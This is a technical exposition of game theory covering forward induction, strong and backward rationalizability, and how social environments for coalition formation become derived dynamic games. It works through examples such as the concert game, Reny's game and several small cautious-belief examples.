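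With three players, the answer also depends on whether a surprising move by one player casts doubt on the others. Suppose that a third player, Charlie, makes the last move in the game with common interests. If Ann surprises Bob by continuing, he may stop believing that she is rational, but he has no new evidence about Charlie. If he still believes that Charlie is rational, he expects Charlie to continue, so he continues too, and Ann has no reason to stop. Battigalli and Friedenberg point out that only the backward-induction outcome then remains. If Bob instead judges Ann and Charlie as a group, as in the version of strong rationalizability described earlier, he may stop believing that either is rational, and a convention can again lead Ann to stop at once. The difference matters for coalitions, where one member's odd behaviour may or may not make people doubt the rest.

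### Which extra assumptions are safe

An analyst who knows something about the players' beliefs may want to add it to the procedure by allowing only conjectures that fit. This can add outcomes to the prediction as well as remove them. The convention about Stravinsky, for example, restricts Ann's conjectures but brings in an outcome that was excluded before. This happens because of the odd property of strong belief. Bob finds it harder to explain Ann's move if he has to respect both her rationality and the convention, so he gives up trying to explain it that way sooner, and can then believe things that he couldn't believe before.

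Battigalli and Catonini (2025) proved that this can't happen for one class of restrictions. Their paper, *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning*, was published in *Econometrica* in March 2026. They study games in which each player has private information that affects payoffs, called the player's type (here a type doesn't include beliefs). If the added restrictions concern only players' initial beliefs about each other's types, every path of play that is possible with the restrictions is also possible without them.

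The strategies can still change, as one of their examples shows. A sender of type x, y or z sends the message "left" or "right", and a receiver who doesn't know the type responds. The sender's payoff comes first.

| Sender's type | Left, then a | Left, then b | Right, then c | Right, then d | Right, then e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| y | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
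| z | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Without restrictions, the elimination goes like this:

1. Type x never sends "right", which always earns less than "left".
2. The receiver concludes that "right" must come from y or z, so e is never a best response to it.
3. Without e, type y has nothing to gain from "right".
4. The receiver now attributes "right" to z and answers with c.
5. Type z gets 0 from c, so z sends "left" as well.

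All types send "left", and the receiver answers with a or b.

Now suppose that the receiver is certain at the start that the sender is of type z. This rules out some of the receiver's strategies in the first round. A receiver who plans to answer "right" with d or e must have expected "left" from z, and therefore plans to answer "left" with a. Type z then always does better with "left", so the procedure rules out "right" for z before it does so for y. The last type that might have sent "right" is y, and the receiver answers "right" with d instead of c. The path is still "left", now followed by a, which was one of the two paths possible without the restriction. But the unrestricted procedure had eliminated d as an answer to "right".

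Battigalli and Catonini show that their condition can't be relaxed much. Restrictions on players' initial beliefs about each other's behaviour, or on their beliefs about types later in the game, can add new paths. The result is still useful to someone who is unsure about the players' preferences, because a prediction that assumes nothing about the players' initial beliefs about each other's preferences already contains every path that a more detailed model of those beliefs would allow.

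Another safe case is closer to what coalitions do. *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning* (Catonini, 2018) considers players who believe in a particular path of play, for instance because they have agreed on it, but have no fixed beliefs about what happens if someone leaves it. Catonini proves that this kind of belief never adds an outcome that strong rationalizability excludes. He notes that real agreements often specify only the outcome and lapse when somebody deviates.

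The concert game shows why the content of an agreement matters. Suppose Ann and Bob agree only that Ann will stay out, and say nothing about the concerts. If she goes in, Bob can still infer that she wants Bach, so he would choose Bach. She foresees this and goes in, so the agreement isn't credible. The convention about Stravinsky survives because it concerns a choice that Bob never has to make. Catonini traces the trouble to restrictions like this one, because once the behaviour they describe is off the path, later rounds no longer test whether it makes sense.

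A defender of forward induction could reply that Bob gives up the wrong belief when Ann goes in despite the convention. He could instead keep believing that she is rational and conclude that she doesn't accept the convention. A procedure that Catonini calls selective rationalizability works this way. It carries out strong rationalizability in full before adding the restrictions. In the concert game, Ann would already have worked out that Bob will choose Bach, so she could not also be certain that he will choose Stravinsky, and the convention would fail. Catonini proves that both procedures predict the same outcomes for agreements about a path.

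### The order of elimination

The answer can also shift when the analyst removes dominated strategies in a different order. In Guarino's game with an outside option and three choices for Bob, one order leaves Bob with "centre" and another leaves him with "left", though Ann stays out in both cases. Reny's game behaves in the same way. Strong rationalizability begins by removing Ann's "continue, then stop" together with Bob's "continue twice". An analyst who prefers to work from the end of the game could proceed as follows:

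1. Remove only Bob's "continue twice", since he does better by stopping at move 4.
2. Remove only Ann's "continue twice", since at move 3 she now gets 2 by stopping and 0 by continuing.
3. Remove Bob's "continue, then stop", since Ann would now stop at move 3 and leave him with 1.
4. Remove Ann's "continue, then stop", which now earns her 1 instead of 3.

Each step removes a strategy that is strictly dominated at some history. Under this slower order, Ann still stops at once, but Bob is left with the backward-induction strategy "stop" instead of the forward-induction strategy "continue, then stop".

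The order in which conditionally dominated strategies are removed can change which strategies survive, but Chen and Micali prove in *The Order Independence of Iterated Dominance in Extensive Games* (2013) that it doesn't change where the game ends. Given any two orders, they match each strategy that survives the first with a strategy of the same player that survives the second. If all players switch from their strategies to the matching ones, the game still ends at the same terminal history. In Guarino's game, for example, Bob's "centre" is matched with "left", and Ann's "out" with itself. There had been reason to doubt that the outcome would stay the same, because removing conditionally dominated strategies as fast as possible is also a way to begin removing weakly dominated ones, and the order in which weakly dominated strategies are removed can affect where the game ends.

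An analyst who needs only the outcome can therefore remove strategies in any order, as long as they continue until no more can be removed. To also find out what would have happened after a deviation, they have to remove all dominated strategies in every round.

Order independence also helps explain Battigalli's theorem. Working backward from the end of the game is one possible order of elimination, so it must give the same result as any other order. Catonini derives the theorem along these lines.

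### Does a surprising player deserve the benefit of the doubt?

In 1996 Battigalli described strong rationalizability as one of several "controversial deletion procedures", and Battigalli and Siniscalchi concede that it makes "rather strong assumptions" about how people revise their beliefs. For example, at move 2 of Reny's game, continuing is worthwhile for Bob only if he thinks Ann is more likely than not to continue again. Under strong rationalizability, he is certain that she will, although a player who has just done something strange may not seem reliable.

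If Ann's move was rational, she must be hoping that Bob will take 0 at move 4 when he could have 3. Bob has to decide whether she moved by mistake or badly misjudges him, and the second isn't obviously more likely. The concert game is a better case for forward induction because neither player has to be wrong. Going in makes sense for Ann if she expects Bob to choose Bach, and he does choose it.

Under backward rationalizability, by contrast, players believe that the others will behave rationally from now on, whatever has happened so far, and don't try to find a rational explanation for past moves. Battigalli and Catonini describe this as treating an unexpected move as a tremble, a slip that carries no information about later play. Catonini and Penta study how far this reasoning extends beyond games with perfect information and no relevant ties, the only games for which the backward-induction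 algorithm is strictly defined.

| Game | Strong rationalizability | Backward rationalizability |
|---|---|---|
| Two concerts | Ann goes in and both choose Bach | Ann stays out, or both choose Bach, or Ann chooses Bach and Bob Stravinsky |
| Reny's game | Ann stops at once; Bob would have continued | Ann stops at once; Bob would have stopped |

In the concert game, backward rationalizability allows the same three outcomes as ordinary rationalizability, because Bob infers nothing from Ann's choice to give up a payoff of 2.

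Catonini proves that every outcome of strong rationalizability is also an outcome of backward rationalizability. This again follows from the order of elimination, because backward rationalizability amounts to an order that stops before every removable strategy is gone. An analyst who doubts that players interpret surprising moves as rational whenever possible can therefore solve the game both ways. Only the additional exclusions made by strong rationalizability depend on how players explain a surprise.

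## Turning a social environment into a dynamic game

A social environment does not specify what happens when several coalitions want to move at once. For example, countries 1 and 2 may be able and willing to sign one fishing treaty, and countries 2 and 3 another. Herings and colleagues add the missing rules in the same way for every environment, and the result is the derived game.

### The recipe

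The game starts at the original status quo and goes through these steps:

1. List every move that some coalition can make from the current status quo. If two coalitions can make the same change, list it twice.
2. Let each individual agree to or block each move of a coalition that includes them. Everyone decides at the same time, and anyone may agree to several moves.
3. At the same time, let the dummy player put all the listed moves in order.
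4. Carry out the first move in this order to which every member of its coalition has agreed. This changes the status quo.
5. Show everyone what each individual decided and which order the dummy player chose.
6. Repeat from the new status quo. Stop when individuals have blocked every move, when no coalition has a move, or when the last stage is over.
7. Give each individual the payoff of the final status quo. The dummy player always gets zero.

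Suppose all three countries agree to every treaty they could sign, and the dummy player has put the treaty between countries 2 and 3 first. Then countries 2 and 3 sign it. If country 3 instead blocks that treaty, countries 1 and 2 sign theirs, which is second in the order.

The set M(h) contains the moves available after history h, and Mᵢ(h) contains those that involve individual i. An action of individual i assigns 1 (agree) or 0 (block) to each move in Mᵢ(h). An action of the dummy player is a permutation (a complete ordering) of M(h). There are at most K + 1 stages, numbered from 0 to K.

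Unlike the player that game theorists usually use to represent chance, the dummy player does not act with known probabilities, so each individual needs a conjecture about the ordering as well as about the other individuals. None of the steps uses the size of a payoff, and Guarino builds the same game from rankings alone.

### The complete game for one individual

The smallest interesting case has one individual, who is at x0 and can move alone to x1 or x2. The payoffs are 1 at x0, 2 at x1 and 3 at x2, and there are no further moves from x1 or x2. The individual has four actions and the dummy player has two orderings, which gives eight results.

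| Individual's action | Dummy player puts x1 first | Dummy player puts x2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Block both moves | x0, worth 1 | x0, worth 1 |
| Agree only to x1 | x1, worth 2 | x1, worth 2 |
| Agree only to x2 | x2, worth 3 | x2, worth 3 |
| Agree to both moves | x1, worth 2 | x2, worth 3 |

The ordering matters only if the individual agrees to both moves. She can avoid that risk by agreeing only to x2, as the solution predicts.

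Agreeing to two moves and leaving the choice to a dummy player makes sense in larger coalitions, though it may seem odd that someone acting alone can do it too. Someone who would accept either of two joint projects, and doesn't know which one the others will accept, has a better chance of getting one of them by agreeing to both.

### Why there is no fixed order of proposals

Most games about forming coalitions specify who proposes first, who responds, and who proposes next after a rejection. Herings and colleagues object that real procedures are often too loose to fit such rules, so the solution may depend heavily on a rule the analyst chose arbitrarily.

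One of their examples shows that the order of turns can determine the outcome. Two individuals start at x0, where both get 0. Individual 1 can move to x1, with payoffs (2, 1), and individual 2 can move to x2, with payoffs (1, 2). Neither move can be reversed. They could be two firms that each want their own technical standard but would rather adopt the other's than have none. Whoever has the first turn moves immediately, so the game ends at x1 if individual 1 goes first and at x2 if individual 2 does.

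In the derived game, both can act in the same stage. If only one agrees to move, that move goes ahead, and if both agree, the ordering determines which move goes ahead. Both x1 and x2 remain possible in the solution, which seems right when nothing is known about who will be quicker.

Herings and colleagues also object that sequential games of this kind, such as one by Francis Bloch, usually assume that people who have joined a coalition must stay in it and can't propose changes later. In the derived game, an agreement lasts only as long as no coalition has both the power and the wish to replace it.

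### What each choice costs

The derived game still has a procedure, although nobody has a fixed turn.

Because everyone decides at once, individuals can't wait to see whether the others will join. They also can't make their consent conditional ("I'll sign if you do") or indicate which of two acceptable moves they prefer. Nobody gains an advantage by speaking first or last, but coordination is harder. Without cautious conjectures, for example, two people might each block a change they both want.

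Only one move can go ahead in each stage, and all other agreements lapse. If firms A and B want to merge and so do firms C and D, only one pair can merge in the first stage. The other pair has to agree again in the next stage, which is possible only if the analyst has listed their merger as a move from the new status quo.

The game ends after a stage in which individuals block every move, so an individual can wait for a stage only if someone else moves. An analyst who finds this too restrictive can change it in the social environment, because the framework allows an individual to "move" from x to x. Herings and colleagues distinguish this from making no move. It leaves the status quo unchanged, but the game continues.

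In Chwe's framework coalitions act publicly. In the derived game, everyone also sees who agreed to moves that were not carried out. Suppose country 1 was willing to sign a treaty with country 2, but country 2 signed with country 3 instead. Country 3 then knows that country 1 was willing, and can use this to predict what country 1 will do next. Players therefore have more evidence for forward induction. This assumption is realistic for a roll-call vote but not for secret talks, where outsiders learn only which treaty was signed.

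Only the final outcome counts, so there is no discounting, and a payoff is worth the same whenever it comes. That is harmless if the talks take an afternoon, but not if a strike costs both sides money every week. The analyst could treat "a deal after one week" and "a deal after two weeks" as different outcomes, but this makes the environment larger.

The game needs a last stage because individuals receive a payoff only when it ends. In that stage, a coalition can act knowing that no one can respond, which can distort the prediction. In the prisoners' dilemma, for example, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. As a social environment, it can start with both cooperating and let either player switch at any time. In a game with one stage, a player who defects gets 3 and the other can't respond. With two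 stages, the other player can then defect too, which reduces the first defector's payoff to 1.

The last stage causes no problem if no sequence of moves ever returns to an earlier outcome. The analyst can then include enough stages for the longest sequence, and adding more changes nothing. If moves can be reversed, as in the prisoners' dilemma, there is no longest sequence, and any limit on the number of stages is arbitrary. The players also know when the game will end, although it is meant to model negotiations that stop at an indefinite time. The analysis therefore looks for outcomes that keep appearing as the number of stages grows.

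Beliefs about the dummy player are almost unrestricted. The dummy player always gets zero, so no ordering is better for it than another, and the procedure never eliminates one. Individuals may also disagree about the ordering. In the example with the two firms, each may be almost certain that its own move will come first. The paper assumes that individuals treat the ordering as independent of what the others decide, but notes that dropping this assumption causes no difficulty.

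This freedom means that the analyst doesn't have to guess who will be quicker, but it makes the predictions less precise. If the analyst knows how a real institution chooses between competing agreements, it is better to use that knowledge. For example, if a committee's rules require it to deal with the oldest proposal first, the analyst can fix the ordering accordingly.

### From weights to orderings to a mediator

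The authors have modelled the choice between agreed moves in three ways. In the earliest version, Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2000), in *Social Rationalizability*, used weights instead of a dummy player. Each individual gives every available move a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. If A is the set of moves to which all the necessary people have agreed, the individual expects move m from A with probability

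q(m) / (sum of q over all moves in A)

Suppose the weights are 1/2 for x1, 1/3 for x2 and 1/6 for x3. If only x1 and x3 are agreed on, the individual expects x1 with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4 and x3 with probability 1/4. Equal weights would make all agreed moves equally likely.

Beliefs about orderings are more flexible than weights, under which the relative chances of two moves never depend on which other moves people have agreed to. For example, someone might think that the ordering is almost certainly either x1, x2, x3 or x3, x2, x1, with both equally likely. If people agree on all three moves, x2 then has almost no chance, but if they agree only on x1 and x2, each has a chance of about one half. No weights could produce this pattern, whereas a suitable belief about orderings can reproduce any set of weights.

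*Social Rationalizability with Mediation* (Herings, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2022) replaces the dummy player with a mediator whose rule picks one move from every possible set of agreed moves. Like the dummy player, the mediator always gets a payoff of zero. Individuals hold cautious conjectures about which rule the mediator uses.

With three moves, there are 24 such rules:

- If people agree on only one move, the mediator has to pick it.
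- There are three possible pairs of moves, and the mediator can pick either move from each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.
- If people agree on all three moves, the mediator can pick any of them, which multiplies the total by 3.

Only 6 of these 24 rules correspond to an ordering, but some of the other 18 are also sensible. For example, a mediator in a pay dispute might choose between raises of 2, 3 and 4 percent by always picking the second-highest raise that both sides accept, or the only one if there is just one. The mediator then picks 3 percent if both sides accept all three raises, but 2 percent if they accept only 2 and 3 percent. No ordering could produce both choices, because an ordering that ranks 3 percent highest of the three must also rank it above 2 percent.

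This makes it harder to decide what to agree to. Under an ordering, agreeing to one more move either changes nothing or leads to that move. In the pay dispute, if the union accepts all three raises, the employer can change the mediator's choice from 2 to 3 percent by also agreeing to 4 percent. Side effects like this can prevent a coalition of three or more from settling on the outcome that all its members prefer.

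The 2022 version also changes what individuals can observe. A history records only the moves carried out and which coalition made each one, not who agreed to what. The authors had already taken this approach in 2000, when they suggested that individuals might send their decisions to a mediator who announces only the chosen move. This approach fits secret talks better and makes the game much smaller.

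### How fast the game grows

An individual who is involved in n moves has 2ⁿ actions in that stage, one for each combination of agreeing and blocking. If there are m moves in total, the dummy player has m! orderings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1). For example, if a coalition of two can move to any of three outcomes, each member has 8 actions and the dummy player has 6 orderings, so a single stage has 8 × 8 × 6 = 384 combinations. The number of mediator rules grows much faster than the number of orderings.

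| Moves available to the coalition | Actions for each member | Orderings | Mediator rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 20,736 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 | About 310 billion |

The number of moves depends on both the number of outcomes and the number of coalitions that can act. Suppose three people vote on one bill by majority rule. Any two of them can pass it, and so can all three together, so four moves lead to the same outcome. Each person is involved in three of these moves and has 8 actions, and the moves can be ordered in 24 ways. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 24 = 12,288 combinations for a vote with only two possible outcomes. Leaving out the move by all three, which adds little because any two can already pass the bill, reduces the number of combinations to 384.

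Adding stages makes the game grow even faster, because a strategy has to specify an action for every history. Herings and colleagues (2000) find that each player in the prisoners' dilemma has 2 strategies if the game allows one move and 8 if it allows two. There are 8 because each player has to agree to or block one move at each of three histories: the start, the history in which player 1 has switched, and the history in which player 2 has switched.

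That count includes only the moves that players carry out. In the 2004 version, histories also include everyone's decisions and the ordering. The first stage then has eight possible results, because each player either agrees or blocks and there are two orderings. In two of the eight, both players block and the game ends. The other six continue, so a player has to choose at seven histories, including the start.

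| Stages | Histories, counting only executed moves | Strategies per player | Histories, counting all actions | Strategies per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 128 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 43 | About 8.8 trillion |

Merging strategies that differ only at histories ruled out by their own earlier actions leaves far fewer to test. In the version that counts all actions, the number falls from 128 to 20 for two stages, and from 8.8 trillion to 160,400 for three. The analyst also doesn't need to test the dummy player's strategies, since none of them can be eliminated.

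Analysing only one of two histories is also unsafe, even if they have the same status quo and the same number of stages left. The players may have learned different things about each other in each history, and under forward induction this can change what they do next.

Battigalli's theorem, which would let the analyst find the final outcome by backward induction, also has limited use here because it requires perfect information. The derived game has perfect information only if there is never more than one available move and a single individual can make it. Even the game with one individual and two moves lacks perfect information, because the dummy player chooses an ordering at the same time as the individual acts.

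## Solving the derived game with cautious beliefs

Herings and colleagues solve the derived game with Pearce's elimination procedure, except that they require every conjecture to be cautious. A cautious individual assigns positive probability to every strategy of the others that has survived the earlier rounds. They call the resulting prediction social rationalizability.

### The elimination procedure

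For a derived game with a given number of stages, the analyst tests and removes strategies in rounds, as in Pearce's procedure, except that the test is stricter. A strategy passes if some cautious conjecture about the others' remaining strategies justifies it at every history that it and those strategies allow. Since no round removes any of the dummy player's orderings, a cautious individual always gives every ordering some probability.

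In each round, a cautious conjecture gives positive probability to all the listed strategies, so nothing they can produce will contradict it. One initial conjecture therefore determines what the individual believes at all the histories that matter in that round, and a strategy that is best at the start is also best at the later histories it leads to.

In the entry game, for example, strong rationalizability requires testing the incumbent's plan for a price war again after entry. A cautious incumbent gives entry some probability from the start, so the plan already fails then.

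Caution applies only to strategies that earlier rounds of elimination have not removed. Everyone gives a removed strategy probability zero, so individuals don't guard against irrational moves by others.

### Four examples, with and without caution

Herings and colleagues solve four small environments. Solving them again without caution shows how much the predictions owe to it.

In Example 1, one individual can move from x0, worth 1, to x1, worth 2, or x2, worth 3. A cautious individual gives both orderings some probability, so she expects less from agreeing to both moves than the 3 she gets by agreeing only to the move to x2. Round 1 therefore eliminates every other strategy, and the prediction is x2.

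Without caution, she may be certain that x2 comes first in the ordering. Agreeing to both moves then also earns her 3, so this strategy survives. But the dummy player may put x1 first, so the prediction grows to x1 and x2.

Example 2 has three individuals, each of whom can make one move:

x0 (1, 1, 0) —{1}→ x1 (2, 0, 0) —{2}→ x2 (0, 0, 0) —{3}→ x3 (0, 1, 0)

Individual 3 gets 0 at both x2 and x3, so both of individual 3's strategies survive round 1. Individual 2 gets 0 by stopping at x1. Moving on also leads to 0 if individual 3 stops at x2, but to 1 if individual 3 continues to x3. A cautious individual 2 gives both possibilities some probability and moves on, so round 1 removes stopping. Individual 1 keeps both strategies in round 1, because leaving x0 would earn her 2 if individual 2 stopped. In round 2 she is certain that individual 2 would move on, so leaving x0 would earn her 0. She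 therefore stays, and the prediction is x0.

Without caution, individual 2 may be certain that individual 3 will stop at x2. Individual 2 then loses nothing by stopping at x1, so that choice survives. Individual 1 can still hope for x1, so leaving x0 survives as well. The procedure removes nothing, and all four outcomes remain possible.

In Example 3, the two firms each want their own technical standard. Both get 0 at x0. Individual 1 can move to x1, where the payoffs are (2, 1), and individual 2 can move to x2, where they are (1, 2). In Example 4 the individuals have the same moves, but both prefer the status quo. The payoffs are (3, 3) at x0, (1, 2) at x1 and (2, 1) at x2. The next table gives individual 1's payoffs in both examples, and individual 2's are symmetric.

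| What individual 2 and the dummy player do | Example 3: agree | Example 3: block | Example 4: agree | Example 4: block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual 2 blocks | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Individual 2 agrees, x1 comes first | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Individual 2 agrees, x2 comes first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In Example 3, agreeing is never worse than blocking and is better in the first two rows. Cautious individuals give these rows some probability, so both agree, and the ordering determines whether the outcome is x1 or x2. In Example 4, blocking is never worse than agreeing and is better in the first two rows, so both block and the outcome is x0.

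Without caution, each individual may be certain of the situation in the last row, where the other's move goes ahead whatever they do. Both of their strategies then survive. In Example 3, both firms may therefore end up at x0, the worst outcome for both, because each is sure that the other will act. In Example 4, the individuals may leave an outcome that both like best.

| Example | Prediction with caution | Prediction without caution |
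|---|---|---|
| 1 | x2 | x1, x2 |
| 2 | x0 | x0, x1, x2, x3 |
| 3 | x1, x2 | x0, x1, x2 |
| 4 | x0 | x0, x1, x2 |

Without caution, strong rationalizability excludes no outcome in Examples 2, 3 and 4. The predictions in these examples therefore come almost entirely from caution, and forward induction contributes nothing. Three of the examples have a single stage, so there are no past moves to interpret, and in Example 2 no player's choice depends on why another player moved earlier.

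In Example 2, caution matters because individual 2 gets the same payoff at x1 and x2. If x2 were worth even slightly more to individual 2, moving on would be better whatever individual 3 did, and the prediction would be x0 even without caution. The ties in Examples 3 and 4 are harder to avoid because they come from the rules of the derived game, so they occur even if nobody is indifferent between any two outcomes. An individual's decision makes no difference when another move comes first in the ordering, or when a move needs several people and someone else blocks it.

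Herings and colleagues justify caution by saying that people take care when they lose nothing by it. This makes caution a way to break ties, and a small cost can outweigh it. Suppose a firm in Example 3 had to pay 0.01 to announce its standard, whether or not it was adopted. If the firm thought there was only one chance in a thousand that its announcement would matter, it could expect to gain at most 0.002, so it might not announce. Caution also can't break a tie between two equally good outcomes, which is why individual 3 keeps both strategies in Example 2.

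The prediction also depends on where the game starts. If Example 2 started at x1, individual 2 would move on and individual 3 might or might not continue, so the prediction would be x2 and x3. In their 2022 version, Herings and colleagues make the original status quo part of the definition of a social environment.

### How the number of stages affects the answer

The prediction for Example 2 assumes that the game has at least three stages. With one stage, individual 1 can move to x1 and keep her payoff of 2, because nobody can respond. With two stages, individual 2 acts last and gets 0 at both x1 and x2, so individual 2 may choose either one, and individual 1 may or may not risk leaving.

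| Number of stages | Prediction in Example 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | x1 |
| 2 | x0, x1, x2 |
| 3 or more | x0 |

Herings and colleagues avoid choosing a particular number of stages. They write Z∞(K) for the set of outcomes that the procedure leaves in a game with at most K + 1 stages, and define the set of socially rationalizable outcomes as a limit superior:

Z∞ = lim sup Z∞(K) as K → ∞

An outcome belongs to this set if it is in Z∞(K) for infinitely many values of K. In Example 2, x1 and x2 appear only in the two shortest games, so the set excludes them.

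If moves can be reversed, the solution may never settle on one outcome. Suppose two people share a flat. Individual 1 wants the heating on and can only turn it on, while individual 2 wants it off and can only turn it off. Let x be the outcome with the heating off and y the outcome with it on, and start at x. Someone who blocks their own move ends the game at the outcome they like less, while moving gives them a chance of a better outcome because the other may fail to reverse it. With cautious conjectures, round 1 therefore removes every strategy that involves blocking, and the two keep reversing each other until the last stage.

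Whoever acts in the last stage gets what they want. If the number of stages is odd, individual 1 acts last and the game ends at y. If it is even, individual 2 acts last and the game ends at x. Each outcome occurs for infinitely many game lengths, so both are socially rationalizable.

The prediction includes both outcomes only because the analyst, unlike the two people, doesn't know the number of stages. An analyst who knows of a deadline should solve the game with that deadline, which in this case gives a single outcome.

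Using the limit superior also ensures that there is always a prediction. If an outcome had to appear in every game above a certain length, the heating example would have no prediction at all. The proof that Z∞ is never empty takes three steps:

1. In any round, take any cautious conjecture an individual could hold. The individual has finitely many listed strategies, so at least one of them has the highest expected payoff. That strategy is also best at the later histories it leads to, so it passes, and nobody ever runs out of strategies.
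2. The lists are finite, so the procedure stops. The remaining strategies lead to at least one outcome, so Z∞(K) is never empty.
3. There are infinitely many values of K but only finitely many outcomes. At least one outcome must therefore be in Z∞(K) for infinitely many values of K.

### Prudent rationalizability and iterated admissibility

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, also combine caution with strong rationalizability. They define their concept, prudent rationalizability, for games in which players may be unaware of some available actions. In each round of elimination, a strategy must be rational given beliefs that assign positive probability to all of the other players' remaining strategies that lead to the current point of the game.

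This procedure is the same as iterated admissibility, the repeated removal of all weakly dominated strategies. Meier and Schipper (2023) prove this for games with unawareness, and De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, proves a version for ordinary games. The connection comes from Pearce's result that a strategy is a best response to some conjecture that gives everything positive probability exactly when no pure or mixed strategy weakly dominates it. Since one initial conjecture is enough for each round, the analyst can look for weakly dominated strategies in the payoff table and ignore the order of moves.

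The analyst has to remove all the weakly dominated strategies of all players in each round, as another small environment shows:

x0 (1, 1) —{1}→ x1 (1, 1) —{2}→ x2 (0, 0)

For example, individual 1 could exchange a contract for an equally good one, which individual 2 could then cancel, to the loss of both. Individual 1 has the following payoffs:

| Individual 1's strategy | Individual 2 would keep the new contract | Individual 2 would cancel it |
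|---|---|---|
| Exchange the contract | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the old contract | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the old contract weakly dominates exchanging it, so round 1 removes exchanging. Round 1 also removes cancelling, since individual 2 would only lose by it, and the prediction is x0. If the analyst removed only cancelling at first, exchanging the old contract would become as good as keeping it, and both x0 and x1 would remain.

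In 1984 Pearce proposed a cautious version of his own procedure, which gives this second answer. It first removes strategies that are not a best response to any conjecture, then those that are not a best response to any cautious conjecture, and keeps alternating between the two tests. The first step removes cancelling, so individual 1 has nothing left to be cautious about in the second. Herings and colleagues argue that the logic of caution requires the stricter, cautious test in every round.

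The contract example gives weak support to the stricter test. Individual 1 turns down an equally good contract because individual 2 might cancel it, but the next round shows that no rational person would cancel. She loses nothing by refusing, but she also loses nothing by accepting if she is sure that individual 2 is rational. The exclusion of x1 is therefore less convincing than the exclusion of x0 in Example 3, where each firm has a reason to act even after it has worked out what the other will do.

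Social rationalizability also differs from iterated admissibility in one respect. Herings and colleagues require individuals to treat the others' choices as independent, whereas iterated admissibility allows them to be correlated. Suppose that Ann and Bob each agree to or block a proposal, and Carol has four options:

- take 3 for certain
- a bet that pays 8 if both agree
- a bet that pays 8 if both block
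- a bet that pays 4 if they do the same thing

The bets pay nothing if Carol loses. If she thinks Ann and Bob will almost certainly do the same thing, and are equally likely to agree or to block, each bet is worth about 4 to her. The last bet is then a best response, so iterated admissibility does not eliminate it in the first round.

If Carol has to treat the choices of Ann and Bob as independent, she can't hold this conjecture. The last bet can be worth as much as each of the other two only if "both agree" and "both block" are equally likely. With independent choices, each then has probability at most one quarter, so the last bet is worth at most 4 × 1/2 = 2. This is less than the 3 she could have for certain, so the bet fails the test. In the derived game, this issue can arise with only two individuals, because the dummy player counts as a third player. An analyst using iterated admissibility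 as a shortcut should therefore allow correlated conjectures, as Herings and colleagues say one can.

### When caution and forward induction conflict

In the four examples, caution only removed outcomes, but it can also bring back strategies that strong rationalizability eliminates. In the following game, Ann again chooses first whether to go in, and her payoff comes first.

| Ann's plan | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
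|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| In, then top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| In, then bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without caution, round 1 removes "in, then bottom", which always earns Ann less than staying out. "In, then top" survives because she expects to earn 2 from it if she is certain that Bob will choose left. If Ann goes in, Bob must therefore believe that she will choose top, so round 2 removes left. Expecting this, Ann stays out.

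With caution, round 1 also removes "in, then top", because staying out weakly dominates it. This leaves Ann with no strategy in which she goes in. The removed strategy was the only rational explanation for her going in, and it gave Bob his reason to choose right. Without it, he keeps both left and right.

If Ann does go in, she is either rational but careless or not rational at all, and the theory has to specify whether Bob should prefer the first explanation. De Vito points out that prudent rationalizability gives priority to caution, as Heifetz and colleagues intended. Bob therefore doesn't have to think of Ann as rational but careless.

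In this game the outcome is the same either way, since Ann stays out. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2019) conjectured in an earlier version of their paper that this is always so. They knew that caution could bring back strategies, but expected every path of play it allowed to be possible under strong rationalizability too. Catonini (2024), in *Iterated Admissibility does not Refine Extensive-form Rationalizability*, shows that the conjecture is false, because iterated admissibility can allow outcomes that strong rationalizability excludes.

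This can't happen in games that meet the conditions of Battigalli's theorem, where iterated weak dominance also leads to the same outcome. But derived games rarely meet those conditions. The analyst has to solve the game with and without caution and compare the results to find out which exclusions depend on it. An outcome that appears only in the cautious solution would need extra scrutiny, because it relies on players not looking for a rational explanation that was available.

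### A mistake in the belief-based definition

Herings and colleagues also give a second definition, modelled on Battigalli's. Like his, it tests all strategies again in each round, but at each history the individual's conjecture has to be cautious about the latest list of the others' strategies that allows that history. They state that this definition keeps the same strategies as their first in every round, and omit the proof because it is similar to Battigalli's.

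The two definitions are not equivalent as printed. In the contract example, both first eliminate two actions, exchanging and cancelling. In round 2, the second definition requires individual 1 to be certain that individual 2 would keep the new contract. Exchanging and not exchanging now both earn her 1, so the second definition readmits exchanging. It therefore predicts x0 and x1, while the elimination procedure predicts only x0.

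In an even simpler environment, the second definition never yields an answer. Suppose that two individuals can replace x0, which is worth 1 to each, with x1, which is worth 0 to each, but only if both agree.

1. In round 1, each thinks that the other might agree. Agreeing could then bring about x1, so it fails the test.
2. In round 2, each is certain that the other will block. Agreeing is now harmless, so it passes.
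3. In round 3, agreeing is back on both lists, so each again thinks that the other might agree, and it fails.

The lists keep alternating, so the limit that is supposed to define the solution doesn't exist. The elimination procedure removes agreeing in round 1 and stops.

Battigalli's version avoids this problem because it doesn't require caution. A player who is certain that the others' strategies are on a short list is also certain that they are on any longer list that contains it, so a conjecture that meets a later round's requirements also meets those of earlier rounds. This doesn't hold when caution is required, because a player who is cautious about the short list gives zero probability to strategies that are only on the longer one, and so isn't cautious about the longer list. De Vito explains that this is why prudent rationalizability has to require explicitly that a strategy survived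 the previous round. Adding the same requirement to the second definition would give the right answer in both the contract example and the one with the unwanted change.

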